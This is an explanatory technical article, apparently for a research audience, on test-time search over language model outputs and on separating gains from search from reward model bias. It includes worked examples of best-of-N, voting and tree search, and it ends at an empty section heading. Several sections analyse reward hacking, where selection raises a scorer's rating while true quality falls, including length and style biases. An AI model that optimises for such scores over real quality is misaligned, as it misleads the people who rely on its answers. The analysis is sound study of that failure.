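# Separating search gains from reward model bias in language model outputs

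## What search over model outputs is, and why its gains are hard to attribute

Search over model outputs aims to get better answers from a language model without retraining it. The model answers the same question many times, or builds an answer in stages with several attempts at each stage, and the system then uses a rule to select which attempts to keep. Researchers usually classify search as test-time scaling, which means using more computation when the model answers. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) distinguishes an internal form, in which the model writes out one long chain of reasoning, from an external form that relies on sampling and on reward models, which are models trained to rate answers. Search is the external form. When answers seem to improve, it is often unclear whether the extra attempts or the rating improved them, or whether a quirk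 of the rating only made them look better.

Search works because a language model can answer the same question in different ways. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Software draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a less likely token. At temperature zero it always picks the most likely one, so repeated runs give much the same answer. At 0.7, a common setting, two runs diverge at some point and can reach different answers.

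Suppose a language model is asked how many pencils a shop has left if it starts with 3 boxes of 12 and sells 10 pencils. The correct answer is 26. The model, called the generator, writes five candidate answers from scratch, and a scorer, which is anything that gives candidates a number for ranking, rates each one. The scores in this example are invented.

| Candidate | Working | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
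| A | 3 × 12 = 36; 36 − 10 = 26 | 26 | 0.9 |
| B | 12 − 10 = 2 left in the open box; two full boxes hold 24; 24 + 2 = 26 | 26 | 0.8 |
| C | 12 − 10 = 2; 3 × 2 = 6 | 6 | 0.5 |
| D | Ten from each box leaves 2; 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 | 6 | 0.4 |
| E | 3 × 12 = 36; 3 × 10 = 30; 36 − 30 = 6 | 6 | 0.3 |

### Choosing among finished answers

Best-of-N sampling draws N complete answers independently and returns the one with the highest score. Here N is five and A scores highest, so the system answers 26.

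Majority vote ignores the scores and returns the most frequent final answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced it under the name self-consistency. The method rests on the hypothesis that correct lines of reasoning agree on a final answer more often than mistaken ones do. The hypothesis fails in the pencil example because three candidates share a misreading (ten pencils sold from every box), so 6 beats 26 by three votes to two. Voting also needs answers that can match, so it works for numbers and multiple-choice letters but not for essays.

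The weighted vote adds up the scores of the candidates that give each answer, instead of counting the candidates. *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Step-Aware Verifier* (2022) proposed it for cases like this one, where more candidates give the wrong answer than the right one. The answer 26 wins with a total of 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7, against 1.2 for the answer 6. A single bad score is also less likely to change the result of a weighted vote. If candidate C's score rises from 0.5 to 0.95, best-of-five returns 6, but the weighted vote still favours 26 by 1.7 to 1.65.

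Coverage and oracle selection are useful reference points for judging any of these rules. Coverage, also called pass@N, is the share of questions for which at least one candidate is correct. The pencil question counts as covered because candidates A and B are correct. Oracle selection uses the answer key to choose a candidate. Its accuracy equals coverage, and no rule that picks from the same candidates can beat it.

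### Searching step by step

Tree search rates unfinished answers and extends the promising ones. Beam search is the simpler kind. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which the generator first writes N opening steps. With N = 4, these might be "3 × 12 = 36", "12 − 10 = 2", "two boxes stay full, so 24" and "3 + 12 = 15". The scorer rates all four, and the search keeps the best N/M. With M = 2 that leaves two, say "3 × 12 = 36" and "two boxes stay full, so 24". The generator then writes M next steps from each of these, which brings the number back to four. The cycle repeats until the answers are complete or the search reaches a limit (40 rounds in the paper's experiments). In a variant called lookahead search, the generator runs up to k steps further before the scorer rates a step, which takes k + 1 times as many samples.

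Monte Carlo tree search can return to a step it has neglected, which beam search can't. The method comes from computer Go. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*, set out its four phases as adapted to language models. Selection walks down the tree of partial answers, and at each state s takes the step a with the largest value of

Q(s,a) + c · √( ln N(s) / N(s,a) )

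where Q is the estimated reward of taking that step, N(s) counts visits to the state, N(s,a) counts how often the search has taken that step, and c sets the appetite for exploring. Expansion has the generator write new steps at the point reached. Simulation plays the answer out to obtain a reward, and backpropagation feeds that reward into the estimates for every step along the path.

Suppose the search has passed through the start of the pencil question ten times. It took "3 × 12 = 36" seven times with an average reward of 0.7, and "12 − 10 = 2" three times with an average of 0.5. With c = 1, the formula gives about 1.27 for the multiplication and 1.38 for the subtraction. The search therefore tries the subtraction next, even though its average reward is lower, because the subtraction has been tried fewer times. The unit of search can also be much larger than a step. *When LLM Meets Tree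 Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews some systems that treat a whole solution as one node and a rewrite of it as the move to another.

In either kind of tree search, a scorer can be used for step guidance, which decides which partial answers to extend, and for final selection, which decides which finished answer to return. Snell and colleagues used one reward model for both, ranking steps during the beam search and then taking a weighted vote over the N finished answers. A search could instead use a reward model for guidance and a plain majority vote for selection. Bad guidance can discard the only partial answer that leads to 26, and no selection rule can then recover it. Even if the search does reach 26, bad selection can still return a different answer.

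### What a reward model's score estimates

Some scorers, such as unit tests that run a program, require no training. A reward model is a scorer trained to predict correctness or human preference. Much of the literature calls reward models verifiers.

An outcome reward model scores a whole answer. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each one by whether its final answer matched the key, regardless of the working, and trained a second model to predict the label. Its score estimates the probability that a solution is correct. A sixth candidate that wrote "3 × 12 = 35; 35 − 10 = 26" would go into the training data as correct, because its two errors cancel. A solution with the right final answer but faulty reasoning is called a false positive.

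A process reward model scores each step of a solution. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people mark individual steps as positive, negative or neutral, producing 800,000 labels across 75,000 solutions. They scored a whole solution by multiplying its step probabilities, so two steps rated 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72. This score is meant to be the chance that every step is right.

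Human step labels are expensive, and a cheaper way of producing labels changes what the score means. In the method described by Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, a model finishes the solution eight times from each step. A "hard" label marks the step correct if any of the eight completions reaches the right answer, and a "soft" label records the proportion that do. For example, a person would mark the step "12 − 10 = 2" correct because the subtraction is true. But if two of the eight completions go on to the correct answer, 26, and the other six multiply by three, the soft label is 0.25. The soft label estimates the chance of reaching the right answer from that step, so it depends on which model finishes the solution. Zhang and colleagues argue that multiplying these scores across steps makes little sense and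 that the last step's score is the natural one to use for the whole solution. Snell and colleagues, who trained their reward model on labels of this type, also found that the last score worked best.

Reward models for open-ended questions usually learn from comparisons between two answers. Under the standard Bradley–Terry model, described in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), the probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the answers' scores and σ is the logistic function. An answer that scores 2 points higher has an 88% chance of being preferred. This probability doesn't measure whether the answer is true. A newer family of models writes out a critique or judgment in words. V, Rathee and Anand (2025) call these generative verifiers in *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time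 Scaling*.

### Noise and bias in the scorer

Scorers make two kinds of error, which affect search differently. Scorer noise varies independently from one candidate to the next. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) models each score as the candidate's true quality plus an independent random error. Scorer bias systematically favours some feature, such as length or style. If the scorer in the pencil example overrates short working, candidates C and D both gain. A weighted vote over many candidates tends to average out noise but not bias, which adds up across every candidate that has the favoured feature.

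Bias often starts in the training labels. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that neural networks tolerate considerable random label error, but errors in a consistent direction are likely to end up in the reward model. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects the documented cases, which include biases toward length, agreement with the user, particular answer positions and even redundant whitespace. Another bias is a preference for the style of particular language models, which *One Bias After Another* (2026) estimates accounts for about 1% of the variation in reward rankings on average, but 4–16% with individual models. These modest shares matter because search picks from the top of the ranking, and under strong enough selection the score can keep rising while true quality falls, which is known as reward hacking.

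### A short history

The modern practice took shape in 2021, when Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school mathematics problems, together with the trained verifiers described above. Majority vote followed in 2022 and removed the need for a trained scorer. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues argued for step-level scoring. In 2024, researchers, notably Snell and colleagues, began to study how best to divide a fixed test-time compute budget between sampling and search. The models in these papers are now several generations old, but the methods remain in use. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), for example, applies best-of-N to long tasks that take an AI system many actions.

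### The attribution problem

Cobbe and colleagues reported that a 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model, a boost they likened to a 30-fold increase in size. The larger model gave one answer per problem, while the smaller one generated 100 and a trained reward model chose among them. Because the number of samples and the selection method both changed, the comparison can't show which mattered more. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that sampling and counting alone can produce large gains. On the same benchmark, voting over 40 samples raised the score of Google's PaLM model from 56.5% to 74.4% without a trained scorer. The two studies used different generators, so one figure can't simply be subtracted from the other. Comparisons like that of Cobbe and colleagues are still common; *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling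 in LLM Serving* compares a 3-billion-parameter model using a process reward model with a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family.

More samples raise coverage, and a better selection rule converts more of that coverage into correct answers. Tree search also steers generation, which changes which candidates exist. A paper that moves from best-of-N with an outcome reward model to beam search with a process reward model changes the steering and the scorer at once, so their effects are hard to separate. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes the same problem in training, where the effect of a reward design is mixed up with the choice of algorithm, the data and the sampling procedure.

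Search can also select for what the scorer favors instead of for quality. An answer key defines what is correct independently of the system. Without one, someone has to judge the outputs, and the judge may share the scorer's biases. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites evidence that length is a dominant style factor in large-scale human voting on chatbot answers. Search with a scorer that overrates long answers could therefore win more votes by selecting longer answers that are no better in substance.

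Reports of a gain often fail to distinguish between three claims, which are that the answers are more often correct, that the reasoning is better, and that the score is higher. The claim about the score is the weakest, because best-of-N selects the highest-scoring of N candidates, and adding candidates can never lower the maximum score. The winning score therefore stays the same or rises as N grows, even if the scores are unrelated to the quality of the answers.

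Correct answers can also rest on flawed reasoning. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) found flawed reasoning behind about 26% of a base model's correct answers, and behind 6–8% after further training. Zhang and colleagues found that judging reward models by final answers alone can favor one that is worse at checking reasoning. They compared a reward model trained on labels from sampled completions with one trained on human step labels. The first did slightly better at best-of-eight selection, with 65.9% of answers correct against 64.9%. It did far worse at locating the first faulty step, scoring 40.1 against 56.5 on F1, a measure that here balances catching errors against passing sound solutions.

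Researchers separate these parts in several ways. Some do so mathematically. For example, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, split best-of-N into a generation phase and a selection phase. Others replace the trained reward model with a vote, a random pick or an easily computed signal such as the generator's confidence in its own text. A random-choice control runs the same search but picks at random wherever the original would use a score. Another design keeps the reward model fixed and varies the search. Experimenters can also hide or alter part of the reward model's input text and see whether its rankings change. Some also check the working in the selected answers.

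## How sampling and selection combine to produce a gain

Yano and colleagues combine the two phases of best-of-N, generation and selection, in one formula for the accuracy S on a single question:

S = Σ C(N,k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(N−k) · A(k), summed over k = 0, 1, …, N

Here p is the chance that one sampled answer to this question is correct, k is the number of correct candidates among the N, and C(N,k) is the number of ways to choose which k are correct. The factors before A(k) give the binomial probability of drawing exactly k correct candidates, which depends on the generator and on N but not on the scorer. A(k) is the chance that selection succeeds when k candidates are correct. It is always 0 when k is 0 and 1 when k is N, so the scorer can only make a difference when there are both correct and incorrect candidates. The formula assumes independent candidates, as in best-of-N.

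Suppose p is 0.3, N is 8, and the system picks one of the eight candidates at random. If k of them are correct, the pick is correct with probability k/8.

| Correct candidates (k) | Probability of drawing k | Chance a random pick is correct | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 19.8% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 29.6% | 25% | 7.4% |
| 3 | 25.4% | 37.5% | 9.5% |
| 4 | 13.6% | 50% | 6.8% |
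| 5 | 4.7% | 62.5% | 2.9% |
| 6 to 8 | 1.1% | 75% to 100% | 0.9% |

Coverage is 94% because only the top row has no correct candidate. But the last column adds up to 30%, the same as the accuracy of a single sample.

### Scores that carry no information

The 30% is one case of a general result. If A(k) = k/N, the sum is the expected number of correct candidates divided by N, which is Np/N = p, so accuracy stays at p for any number of samples.

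The same holds for any scorer whose scores are unrelated to correctness on the question, even if it is perfectly consistent. For example, a reward model might always give the longest answer the highest score, on a question where long answers are right no more often than short ones. Best-of-eight will then return longer answers with higher scores, and 30% of them will be correct.

Coverage, the probability that at least one candidate is correct, can triple without any effect on accuracy. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, writes accuracy as coverage times the probability that the system selects a correct candidate if one exists. With one sample, coverage is 30% and the selection probability is 100%. With eight samples and a random pick, coverage rises to 94%, but the selection probability falls to about 32%. Accuracy stays at 30% because the extra wrong candidates lower the selection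 probability just enough to cancel the rise in coverage.

Majority vote can beat a single sample without a scorer because an answer's frequency carries information about whether it is correct. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, found that voting levelled off at about 45% accuracy on 256 answers from a small Llama model to each of 500 competition mathematics problems. The model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, but on many of the others the wrong answers were scattered, so the correct one was still the most common. However, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models*, describe a generator that gives the correct answer 45% of the time and one particular wrong answer 46% of the time, so with enough samples the vote almost always goes to the wrong answer.

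### What informative scores add

Two candidates are enough to show how information turns into accuracy. Both are correct with probability p², and exactly one is correct with probability 2p(1 − p). In the mixed case, let q be the chance that the correct candidate scores higher. The gain over a single sample, which Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, derive in a slightly different form, is

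p² + 2p(1 − p)q − p = p(1 − p)(2q − 1)

The factor p(1 − p) measures how much the candidates vary in correctness. It is zero if the generator is always right or always wrong on the question. The factor 2q − 1 measures how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones, and it is zero when q is one half. If either factor is zero, there is no gain, and if q is below one half, the second sample lowers accuracy.

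A simple scorer might accept 80% of correct candidates and 20% of incorrect ones. The system then picks at random from the accepted candidates, or from all candidates if the scorer accepts none. Given one correct and one incorrect candidate, it picks the correct one with probability q = 0.8. If each candidate has a p = 0.3 chance of being correct, a second candidate adds 0.21 × 0.6, or about 13 percentage points. Accuracy rises from 30% to 43% with two candidates and to 62% with eight.

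Chen and colleagues found the same product for a knockout tournament, in which a language model compares candidates in pairs. If the model picks the correct candidate with probability at least q when comparing a correct candidate and a wrong one, each round raises the share of correct candidates by at least p(1 − p)(2q − 1), where p is the share before the round. With q = 0.8, three rounds take eight candidates from 30% correct to at least 72%. That is ten points better than the simple scorer, which also has a q of 0.8. The difference arises because the tournament calculation assumes that each comparison is an independent chance to catch an error, whereas under the simple scorer a wrong answer with a high score keeps that score. Chen and colleagues call the requirement that q exceed one half for every such pair somewhat restrictive. There is also reason to doubt the independence assumption,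 since Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers on one mathematics benchmark fooled at least six of eight language-model judges.

For more than two candidates, Dorner and colleagues show that the accuracy of best-of-N for a given p depends on the scorer's whole ROC curve, not just on q, the area under it. The curve plots the share of correct answers that pass a cut-off score against the share of incorrect answers that pass it, for every possible cut-off. If the curve is a straight diagonal, correct and incorrect answers pass every cut-off equally often, and Dorner and colleagues' formula for accuracy reduces to p for every N. They tested the formula by sampling and scoring 1,000 answers to each of a few questions, and its predictions fitted closely. However, they used the same answers to estimate the curve and to simulate best-of-N, so the fit is better evidence that the mathematics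 is right than that the formula can forecast new results.

The curve has to come from answers to the same question, because best-of-N compares only those. A scorer that gave high marks to every answer on easy questions and low marks to every answer on hard ones would look informative across a benchmark but add nothing to best-of-N selection. Iyengar found a mild version of this on a benchmark of software repair tasks, where the area under the curve was 0.79 with all tasks pooled but 0.75 within tasks.

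### Why the gain has no unique split

This table shows the effects of sampling and scoring side by side. It again uses p = 0.3, and its informative scorer is perfect.

| | Uninformative scorer | Perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|
| One sample | 30% | 30% |
| Eight samples | 30% | 94% |

Compared with a baseline of one sample and an uninformative scorer, drawing eight samples alone adds nothing, and neither does using a perfect scorer alone, because it has only one candidate to choose. Making both changes adds 64 points. The whole gain is therefore what statisticians call an interaction, in which the effect of one factor depends on the level of the other.

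The share of the 64-point gain credited to search depends on the order in which the samples and the scorer are introduced, because the whole gain appears when the second of them is introduced. A standard analysis of the table would average the effect of each change over both settings of the other and credit each with a "main effect" of 32 points. This equal split comes from the averaging and would appear in any table where neither change has an effect without the other, so it is not evidence that search produced half the gain.

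Epidemiologists face the same problem when two exposures cause a disease together. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* assigns the interaction its own share, based on the rate with both exposures, minus the rate with each alone, plus the rate with neither. Applied to the table, this gives 94 − 30 − 30 + 30 = 64. Another approach calculates the fraction of cases each exposure accounts for separately. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* notes that these fractions need not add up to the combined fraction and can sum to more than 1. In the table, removing the scorer's information would eliminate 100% of the gain, and so would going back to one sample.

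The effect of changing only the scorer, or only the number of candidates, does have a definite answer. With the same eight candidates, replacing an uninformative scorer with the 80/20 scorer above adds 32 points. Going from two candidates to eight adds 19 points with the 80/20 scorer, 43 with a perfect one and none with an uninformative one, so a figure for the value of extra samples means little unless the scorer is also reported.

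With the 80/20 scorer and eight candidates, the gap to oracle selection is 94 − 62 = 32 points, so the scorer has achieved about half of the 64-point gain available. A large gap shows that the scorer is missing correct answers among the candidates, but it doesn't show that a practical scorer could find them.

*Test-Time Self-Play* (Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment similar to the one in the table, using programming problems and an 8-billion-parameter generator. It varied the number of samples under artificial scorers that reject 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of incorrect programs, and under three scorers based on real test cases. More samples helped mainly when the scorer was strong enough to reject wrong programs. The scorer that rejects nothing could not have shown a gain, because the experiment measured the average correctness of accepted programs and that scorer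 accepts all of them. The evidence therefore comes from the other scorers, whose results fit the interaction account.

*ScaleDiag* (2026) tested models on a task outside mathematics and code, locating items on a screen. Oracle selection from eight samples beat the models' single most likely answer by 5.1 to 11.0 points, but choosing the most central of the eight proposed locations changed accuracy by only −1.4 to +0.3 points. The correct location often appeared just once or twice among the eight, so centrality was a poor guide to it. The zero-gain result compares a random pick with one ordinary sample at the same temperature, not with the model's single most likely answer. That answer may be better or worse than an ordinary sample, so even a random pick can appear to gain or lose a little against it.

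### From one question to a benchmark

The 94% in the example applies to a single question with p = 0.3, not to a benchmark where average accuracy is 30%. Iyengar describes an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that solves problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would give 96% coverage. The measured solve rates give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

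An uninformative scorer doesn't change the benchmark average either, because it leaves accuracy at p on every question, whatever p is. Variation in difficulty only reduces what a good scorer could achieve.

### What changes in a tree

Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* that tree search adds no fundamental new capability over parallel sampling, at least in theory, but can save a lot of computation. They cite a number puzzle on which tree search was nearly four times as efficient. The saving depends on judging unfinished answers well.

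Suppose the generator writes four possible next steps and the search keeps one at random. All four come from the same distribution and the choice ignores their content, so the kept step is distributed like a single step sampled without search. The same is true of every later step. Each finished path is therefore an ordinary sample, correct with probability p, and returning one at random gives an accuracy of p.

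This holds only if nothing else filters the paths. Some searches merge duplicate steps, drop answers that reach a length limit, or return whichever path finishes first. These rules can raise or lower accuracy even without a scorer.

The paths in a tree are not independent, though, because many of them share their opening steps. Suppose half of all first steps never lead to a correct answer, and answers that begin with the other half are correct 60% of the time. A single sample is then correct 30% of the time, as before. The table shows four ways of producing eight complete answers.

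| Different first steps | Continuations of each | Coverage | Accuracy of a random pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 94% | 30% |
| 4 | 2 | 89% | 30% |
| 2 | 4 | 74% | 30% |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 30% |

In the bottom row, all eight answers depend on one first step. All eight fail if that step is hopeless, and at least one almost certainly succeeds if it is sound, so coverage is about 50%. Further continuations of the same step could never raise it above that. Bay and Yearick prove more generally that, for a given single-sample accuracy, correlation between attempts can only lower coverage.

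They also give a formula for the effective number of samples, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the correctness of two attempts. In the bottom row ρ is about 0.43, so the eight continuations are equivalent to about two independent ones. This number describes how precisely the attempts measure the generator's success rate, and it can't replace a calculation of coverage.

A tree search has to make up for this loss through good step guidance. Suppose the search starts with eight candidate first steps, keeps one, and generates eight continuations from it. Step guidance and final selection can each be random or perfect.

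| | Random final selection | Perfect final selection |
|---|---|---|
| Random step guidance | 30% | 50% |
| Perfect step guidance | 60% | 99.5% |

The scorer's two jobs, guidance and final selection, each have some effect alone, unlike the extra samples in the earlier table. Perfect guidance alone adds 30 points and perfect final selection alone adds 20. Together they add almost 70, so nearly 20 points come from their interaction. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* likewise treats the effect of verification as an interaction between the generator's coverage, the verifier's ROC and the sampling algorithm's shortcomings.

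The measured value of guidance also depends heavily on the baseline. With perfect final selection, the guided tree beats the randomly pruned tree by about 50 points. It beats ordinary best-of-eight by only about 5 points, because the eight independent answers don't all depend on the same first step.

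## How search magnifies a scorer's errors

In most of the worked examples so far, extra candidates either helped or made no difference. With a real scorer, they can also do harm, because the top-scoring candidate may be overrated.

Suppose the quality of a generator's answers has an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and the scorer adds an independent random error with the same spread. The errors average zero across all candidates, but they are positive on average among winners, the candidates with the highest scores. The winner among eight candidates scores 2.0 on average, with 1.0 from quality and 1.0 from error. Among 100 candidates, the winner scores about 3.5, and half of that is still error. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be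 whoever overestimated the item most.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derives the formula behind the even split, which applies when quality and error are normally distributed. The share of a high score that reflects real quality is the variance of quality divided by the sum of the two variances. If the standard deviation of the errors is twice that of quality, the share drops to one fifth, but it never reaches zero. In the example, the winner's true quality rises from 1.0 to about 1.8 as N goes from 8 to 100, although the score overstates it by a growing amount. Independent errors of this kind reduce the gain from selection, but they can't make quality go down.

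### Scores that rise while quality falls

Quality does sometimes fall, and Khalaf and colleagues use that fall to define reward hacking. They consider selection methods with a setting, such as N, that when increased raises the expected score and moves the returned answers further from the generator's ordinary output. Reward hacking occurs if, beyond some threshold of this setting, the expected true quality is lower than at the threshold, although the score and the distance keep growing. They measure distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For best-of-N, it equals ln N − (N − 1)/N.

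Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurement. Human judgments would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the human. Its preferences between pairs of answers became the training labels for smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and these picked winners from the samples of a 1.2-billion-parameter generator. The gold model then scored the winners. Its scores rose at first and later fell, following the curve

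R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β depend on the smaller reward model. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β). The researchers chose this formula after seeing data up to N = 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to N = 60,000. That is a less extreme extrapolation than it sounds, because d grows very slowly. It goes from about 2.4 to 3.2 over that range.

One comparison helps show whether the overrating comes from the generator or the reward model. A generator with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same d, and the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score was nearly the same. Larger reward models, by contrast, had smaller values of β. In this set-up, the overrating seems to have come from the reward model, although the comparison covered only two generator sizes.

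The design isolates the effect of selecting responses with an imperfect copy of a known standard. It leaves out errors in the standard itself, such as human raters' preference for answers that only look right. A newer study with the same kind of gold model, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), used 8,192 responses per prompt and reward models trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. It describes the highest gain in gold reward as a straight-line function of √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(ln M) by only 40%, so more preference data raises the peak slowly.

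Khalaf and colleagues also give a theorem that, as N grows, the expected true reward under best-of-N either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once, for any bounded, non-negative true reward. This is too general, because it fails for some such rewards. Suppose the answers in the bottom half of the score ranking are all wrong, those between the 50th and 90th percentiles are all right, those from there to the 99.9th are all wrong, and the top 0.1% are all right. Accuracy then rises from 40% with one sample to 61% with three, drops to about 5% with 45, and climbs to 99% with 5,000. The claim does hold if the chance of being correct changes direction at most once as score rank rises. This is a reasonable assumption for many scorers, but it needs checking, because without it accuracy could rise again after it has started to fall.

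### Competition between right and wrong answers

For questions with a definite answer, Yano and colleagues explain the rise and fall by comparing the scores of correct and wrong candidates. Best-of-N succeeds if the best-scoring correct candidate outscores every wrong one. With few candidates, this depends mostly on the average score of each group, but with many it depends on the upper tails, meaning how often each group produces exceptionally high scores.

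Suppose best-of-N uses a scorer whose scores are Gaussian, with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 for correct answers, and mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5 for wrong ones. As in the last section, the generator is right 30% of the time. A correct answer outscores a wrong one in 71% of pairs, so the scorer is quite informative.

| Candidates | Coverage | Median winning score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
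| 1 | 30% | 0.4 | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 1.1 | 39% |
| 6 | 88% | 2.0 | 44% |
| 32 | over 99% | 3.0 | 36% |
| 100 | over 99% | 3.6 | 26% |
| 1,000 | over 99% | 4.7 | 10% |

With 100 candidates, the system does worse than with a single sample, even though the candidates almost certainly include a correct answer and the winning score is far higher. An answer's chance of being correct peaks at 49% at a score of 1.8, then falls to 20% at a score of 4 and about 5% at a score of 5. Incorrect answers have a wider spread of scores, so they account for most of the extreme values. Sampling more candidates pushes the winning score further into that range.

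Yano and colleagues estimate where the trouble starts. The highest of n Gaussian scores with mean μ and standard deviation σ is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln n). Setting this equal for the two groups and solving for n gives

n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

where c stands for correct and w for wrong. In the example the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.5, so n* = e², or about 7.4. This is the point at which the best wrong score catches up with the best correct one, to a first approximation. It isn't the exact optimum, which is 6 in this case, and it ignores how often the generator is right. Agreement this close at so small a number is partly luck. The approximation is poor for small samples, and for that reason the stopping rule that Yano and colleagues build on the formula never stops before 32 candidates. By then the accuracy in the example has already dropped to 36%.

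The formula is also very sensitive to the difference between the standard deviations. If they differ by 0.25 instead of 0.5, n* is about 3,000. If they differ by 0.1, n* is about 5 × 10²¹, which is too many samples for anyone to observe the decline. A small error in estimating the standard deviations can therefore move the predicted turning point from a practical number of samples to an impossible one.

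How accuracy changes depends on which group has the higher mean and which has the wider spread. The table lists the four combinations, with the names Khalaf and colleagues use for the matching patterns.

| Higher mean | Wider spread | Accuracy as N grows | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | Rises towards 100% | Monotonic improvement |
| Correct | Wrong | Rises, then falls towards 0% | Reward hacking |
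| Wrong | Correct | Falls, then rises towards 100% | Reward grokking |
| Wrong | Wrong | Falls towards 0% | Immediate decline |

If the spreads are equal, the group with the higher mean wins in the end.

To see which case is common, Yano and colleagues ran six reward models on a public collection of mathematics and programming answers, with 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of problem and generator. Correct answers had higher mean scores overall, but wrong answers often had larger variance, which is the combination that leads to reward hacking. Accuracy leveled off or fell in some of the settings they plot. In about 11% of the problem instances they checked, wrong answers had the higher mean, so even the second sample would be expected to lower accuracy. These comparisons show that the conditions for hacking are common. Because n* depends so much on small differences, they don't show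 that hacking begins at the values of N that people use.

Their stopping rule needs no answer key. It fits two bell curves to the scores seen so far, treats the higher one as the correct answers, and stops sampling if the lower curve is wider and the number of samples has passed the estimated n*. In the detailed results, which cover the reward model with the most frequent hacking, the rule raised accuracy on the problems where hacking occurred and used fewer samples, but it did not raise accuracy on the problems where best-of-N was still improving.

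### Noise, bias and the shape of the tails

Ordinary noise in the scorer wouldn't produce this difference in spread. If the scorer's errors were unrelated to correctness, they would widen the scores of correct and wrong answers equally, and with Gaussian errors and a higher mean for correct answers, accuracy would rise towards 100%. Wrong answers can only have the wider spread if their true quality varies more or if the scorer makes larger errors on them. In the second case, the errors depend on the kind of answer being scored, so they aren't pure noise.

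The Gaussian assumption is doing a lot of work here too. Keep the errors independent and equally spread in both groups, keep the means one point apart, and change only the tails:

- Gaussian errors become rare so quickly that a lead of one point eventually decides everything, and accuracy approaches 100%.
- If errors become rarer by a constant factor of e for each extra point, accuracy levels off at about 54%. At any high score, correct answers are e times as frequent, relative to their number, as wrong ones.
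- If the tail follows a power law, with occasional enormous errors, the one-point lead stops mattering. Accuracy rises at first and then sinks back towards the 30% of a single sample.

So independent noise can undo the gain from search if its tails are heavy enough, though in these examples it can't push accuracy below its starting level. The general version of the theory, which uses extreme value theory instead of bell curves, covers these cases, but n* doesn't account for them. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* gives some evidence that real scores depart from the bell curve. It plots gold scores for four prompts against a Gaussian reference and finds systematic departures, particularly in the tails, where they matter.

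Bias matters only if it favours some answers to a question over others. Suppose a scorer ranks answers only by length, longest first, and a fifth of the candidates are long. With ten candidates, there is an 89% chance that at least one is long and the system returns a long answer. If long answers are right 10% of the time and short ones 35%, accuracy drops from 30% to about 13%. If long answers are right 50% of the time and short ones 25%, accuracy rises from 30% to about 47%.

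In the second case, a scorer that ignores the content of the answers raises accuracy by 17 points. More of the returned answers are correct, but this isn't evidence that the scorer can judge reasoning. Accuracy also stops rising at 50%, the accuracy of long answers in general, however many candidates the system draws. If the scorer's error were independent and Gaussian, drawing more candidates could still improve accuracy.

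A bias can also help at first and do damage later. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on data in which longer answers were always better, so it learns that longer is better without limit. This rule works under light selection, when the selected answers have lengths like those in the training data, but fails under heavy selection, when they are longer than any answer in that data. Gao and colleagues expect that such failures caused most of the decline they measured, since independent Gaussian noise couldn't have. They inferred this from the shape of the curve and didn't test it by removing a particular bias.

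Combining several reward models should cancel the errors that differ between them but leave the errors they share. This fits earlier work, cited in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), which found that such ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it.

### Pruning in step-by-step search

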